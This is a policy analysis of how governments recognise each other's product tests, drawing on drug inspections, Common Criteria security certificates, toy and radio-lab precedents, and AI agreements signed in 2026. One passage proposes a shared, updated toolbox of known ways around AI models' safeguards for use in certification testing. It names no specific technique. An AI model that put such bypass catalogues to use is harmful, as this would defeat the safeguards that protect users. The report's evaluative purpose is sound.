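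The EU-US mutual recognition agreement on drug inspections revived after a 2012 law let the FDA recognise foreign governments' inspections. The FDA then took five years to assess the inspectorates of all 28 EU members, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. It accepted the first eight in 2017, including those of France, Italy and the United Kingdom, according to JD Supra's *FDA to rely on drug inspections*, and the last, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. The EU, which had only one inspectorate to assess, confirmed the FDA's competence in June 2017, and EU members have been able to rely on FDA inspections since that November, according to EMA's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections*.

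The US and EU therefore took 21 years from signing their agreement to accept each other's medicines inspections. *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections* (Brennan, 2019) reported that companies could then stop retesting American-made medicines on arrival in Europe. But the agreement covered only certain human medicines, according to *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, a notice from the Belgian regulator (FAMHP, 2019).

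Whether people can measure the thing being certified does not explain this record well. A second laboratory can repeat a test of radio emissions in a day, and a mistake usually means interference, not a death. But laboratories can measure electrical faults too, so measurability explains the difference between the telecommunications and electrical annexes less well than it seems to. It does not explain the record on medicines at all, because inspecting a factory takes a lot of judgement.

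The attitude of the regulator that had to rely on the results explains more. Trade negotiators signed the agreement, but the FDA and the workplace-safety agency would have been held responsible for a bad product. The FDA changed its position once it had legal authority and its own reason to rely on European inspectors, which freed its staff to visit factories elsewhere. It also examined the European inspectorates itself, partly by observing their existing audits of one another. Sharing trade secrets had been a serious obstacle, but in 2017 the FDA and the EU agreed on terms for exchanging full inspection reports that included them.

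For frontier models, the medicines annex is probably the better guide, because government institutes do much of the testing. If twenty governments each assessed the other nineteen, they would make 380 assessments. At the FDA's pace of 28 in five years, each government would need more than three years to finish its nineteen. A shared review of each institute would cut the total to 20, but every government would then have to trust the reviewers.

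### Common Criteria certificates

The closest precedent for chips is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose member governments agree to recognise each other's security certificates for IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The certificates are based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of these products.

Suppose a company wants to have a firewall certified in Sweden and sell it to a ministry in New Zealand. Its maker writes a document listing the threats the firewall should resist and the protections it provides. A laboratory licensed in Sweden tests the firewall against those claims. A Swedish government body reviews the laboratory's work and signs a certificate, and the ministry can rely on that certificate without repeating the test. Before a country may issue certificates, experts from other member countries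 watch it certify real products, and they check its work again later.

Sweden and New Zealand use criteria that neither country wrote alone, so a New Zealand official can read a Swedish certificate without learning Swedish law. The official still has to check what the product's maker claimed.

Many members of the Common Criteria arrangement use certificates but don't issue them. The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, and Qatar had become the eighteenth issuing member in March 2023. New Zealand stopped issuing certificates in 2021 because it was no longer worth the effort, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A government without the staff to test products can therefore still use other members' results, and most governments would need to rely on others' results for AI.

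### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

A certificate states an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. At level 2 the laboratory sees some design information, reviews the maker's own tests and looks for obvious weaknesses. At level 4 it studies the design in more detail and examines the source code. At level 7 the maker has to support the design with mathematical proofs.

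Under the original arrangement, from 2000, members recognised certificates up to level 4. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, since September 2014 they have automatically recognised certificates only up to level 2, or where the product meets a "collaborative Protection Profile". Such a profile lists requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and companies have jointly written for one type of product. Members still recognise certificates issued before the change.

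The old system let a maker earn a high level for modest claims. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 against a profile that assumed users were well managed and not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but it provided little information about the security of a computer exposed to criminals on the internet. Laboratories in different countries could also interpret the general methods for level 4 differently.

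In its *Vision Statement*, the Common Criteria Management Committee, which governs the arrangement, wanted profiles to produce "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective evaluation results" without making products much more expensive or slower to reach the market. It proposed basing recognition on the level that members could achieve in common. If the Swedish firewall had a level 4 certificate without an agreed profile, New Zealand would now have to recognise it only up to level 2.

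Governments have promised to accept each other's security certificates for ordinary purchases. Even at the lower levels, though, a member may refuse a certificate if recognition would break its own law, and it may decline to rely on one for a system that handles classified information.

Governments also have to find taking part in mutual recognition worth the effort. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cybersecurity agency thought that testing individual products was becoming less important, and few British buyers or developers asked for it. Britain still recognises other members' certificates.

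China and Russia are outside the arrangement. China has adopted the Common Criteria text as a national standard, so its laboratories work from much the same rules as those in Germany or Japan. But China and the arrangement's members do not have to accept each other's certificates. Similarly, a shared standard for AI tests would not make China and the United States accept each other's results.

### The EU's own scheme

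Since February 2025 the EU has run its own certification scheme, EUCC, which uses the Common Criteria but is based on an EU regulation. EUCC replaces the national schemes that some members used to run, and its certificates are valid in every member state. A country outside the EU needs an agreement with the Union for its certificates to count under EUCC.

EU countries still belong to the worldwide arrangement individually, and Cyprus joined it six months after the European scheme started. The two systems share a method but have different legal effects. A Cypriot ministry could recognise a Japanese certificate under the worldwide arrangement, but that certificate would not satisfy an EU law that required an EUCC one.

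### What this means for AI chips

The European scheme grew partly out of an agreement under which a smaller group of governments recognised certificates for smart cards and similar chips at assurance levels far above 2. These governments trusted one another's certificates because they shared a written standard and because a few specialised laboratories did most of the evaluations and met regularly to agree on which attacks to try and how to rate them.

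A similar certificate could support the attestation checks that governments want for AI chips. A laboratory would try to extract the secret key from an H200, and the certificate would record how well the chip resisted. Malaysia and Singapore issue certificates under the worldwide arrangement, so they could use the same certificate as the United States. The US export-control office could make it a licence condition, and Malaysia could require it for its own data centres.

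Writing the profile could take years. The arrangement already has one for dedicated security components, the parts of a device that store and protect secret keys. The group that wrote it published its first draft document in December 2016 and version 1.0 in September 2020. Drafts of version 2 were still out for comment in September 2024. By comparison, Nvidia now introduces a new generation of AI chips every year or two.

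To standardise attack testing, another group wrote "toolboxes" for products that recognise fingerprints, faces, eyes or veins, so that every laboratory would try the same kinds of fakes. Governments could agree on a similar toolbox of known ways around AI models' safeguards and update it as people found new ones. Publishing it would help developers prepare for the test, but this is less of a problem when the goal is to block known attacks than when it is to measure how a model normally behaves.

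The remaining difficulty is China. In the H20 dispute, Beijing wanted assurance that an American chip contained no hidden function. A Common Criteria certificate covers only how well a product meets its listed claims, so even an accurate one might not resolve that concern.

### What governments have agreed on AI

Governments signed several AI agreements in the autumn of 2026, and none of those described here obliges anyone to accept another country's test.

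Britain and Canada came closest to mentioning mutual acceptance of verdicts. In October they renewed a partnership on AI security that dates from 2024. In a statement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they promised to cooperate on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. But the statement mentions recognising practices, not test results, and a Canadian regulator may still ignore a British verdict.

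Canada has a firmer arrangement with the United States for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Since 1995 the two governments have jointly run a programme that validates these modules against a US standard. Laboratories test the modules, and both governments accept the resulting certificates. They started with a single written standard and a joint office to apply it, whereas Britain and Canada have neither for AI.

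The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 goes into more detail on testing. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed it, along with nine companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, France and Japan had not signed September's Call for Control. The governments of the US and China, where most frontier models come from, did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit reported.

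The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. An official in Sierra Leone could then compare British and Japanese results without running either test.

They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities have "established or recognized", backed by independent third-party evaluation. A government may therefore adopt another country's standard, but the declaration does not require it to. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but it would never work without regulators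 to follow up.

The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. The ten governments say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join the following week.

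The declaration sets up five working groups, including one on supply chain security hubs and one on security and resilience, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. These groups could arrange for members to share chip inspection reports. According to the published accounts, though, no member has to accept another's inspection or certificate. Malaysia, which has many of the data centres of concern, is not a signatory.

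American officials did not treat a signature as proof of good controls either. Four days after the ceremony, the new US rule took effect, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and for most of those going to the United Arab Emirates. Both governments had just signed and agreed on what to protect, but Washington still wanted to decide on each sale itself.

Britain's planned Manchester Compact is a proposal for the G20. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, including one that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. It does not name the experts or specify whether one country would have to accept another country's experts. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the UK AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the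 G20 meets in Miami, and Britain wants agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027.

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which makes it a more valuable forum but makes agreement harder. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but by November he was saying that he did not mind some guardrails. Britain has offered its institute's expertise to other countries, and a government could accept that offer and choose to rely on British tests without waiting for a compact.

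### How countries score on recognition

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an index published by the World Internet Conference in November 2026, tries to measure how well prepared 24 countries are to address the risks of frontier AI. It uses 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the work, and Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to it.

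Most of the indicators concern arrangements at home, such as laws, safety testing and incident reporting, but one covers "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity". It has six parts:

1. The national accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement.
2. The country has an agreement or joint statement with another on AI regulation.
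3. It has a channel for cross-border AI disputes or complaints.
4. It has taken part in a joint investigation, enforcement or information exchange on AI since 2024.
5. A court or authority has ruled on a foreign AI provider since 2024.
6. It reviews foreign AI services for compliance or market access.

The index gives each country a tier on this indicator, from S, the highest, to D. Tier S requires all six. Tier A requires both the fourth and the fifth, plus either the third or the sixth. Tier B requires the fourth or the fifth, and tier C requires the third or the sixth. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, reached tier S or A.

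That low figure is weaker evidence about recognition than the indicator's name suggests. Signing an accreditation arrangement or a regulatory cooperation agreement counts only towards tier S, so a country that had done both and nothing else would get a D. Another country could get an A without ever accepting a foreign certificate, by punishing a foreign chatbot company, helping with a joint investigation and running a complaints channel. The indicator mostly measures whether a government can act against foreign providers, which is useful to know but is closer to the opposite of trusting their certificates.

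A joint statement such as the Paris declaration would also barely change the scores, because it could raise the score only of a country that already met the other five conditions. The researchers recorded "No" wherever they found no public evidence, so some governments may do more than their tier implies.

Fourteen of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, standards work and shared evaluation methods, but at most seven have them for recognition and enforcement. The World Internet Conference recommends that governments start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". The FDA and the European inspectorates did roughly this over many years.

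### Whether rivals have relied on each other

Rival governments do rely on laboratories in each other's territory when the question is narrow enough. Since a 2008 law on children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted test results from many laboratories in China. These laboratories test toys against American limits on lead and other hazards, and toy makers use the results to certify their goods for sale in the United States. The commission also accepts some government-owned laboratories if they meet extra conditions meant to protect them from undue influence.

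Toy testing is a good precedent for relying on a certifier in a rival country, with the important safeguard that American officials can buy the same toy or stop it at a port and measure the lead themselves. China has no obvious reason to want toys sold in America tested wrongly, and a false result would mainly hurt its own exporters.

The case against accepting foreign verdicts comes from radio equipment, where recognition had worked well between the United States and Europe. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves devices that emit radio signals for sale in the United States, and it estimated that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of them. In May 2025 the FCC voted to bar laboratories that foreign adversaries, including China, own or control. That September it began withdrawing recognition from several Chinese laboratories.

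The FCC's rule depends on who owns a laboratory, so the commission did not have to show that any laboratory had reported a false measurement. Chinese laboratories were still measuring the same emissions against the same limits, but American officials now saw approval of a device as a security decision. In the H20 dispute, Beijing likewise had doubts about an American chip and named no test that could settle them.

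An AI chip or a frontier model is much more like the radio equipment than the toys. Both governments already treat chips and models as a security matter, and neither could test for a hidden function at the port. Despite political suspicion, a government might accept a claim about a chip's memory bandwidth, because the buyer can check it in an afternoon, but it would not accept a claim that a model is safe to run in a power station.

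AI talks between American and Chinese officials have stopped well short of an agreement to accept each other's security verdicts. In September 2026 the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, he announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

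Rivals can share a test method much more easily than they can accept each other's results, because each side can run the test on its own computers and keep the result private. Even warning each other, a simpler step, was taking time to arrange. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA reported that the emergency mechanism discussed in September was not yet operating and that communication still depended mostly on direct contact between senior officials.
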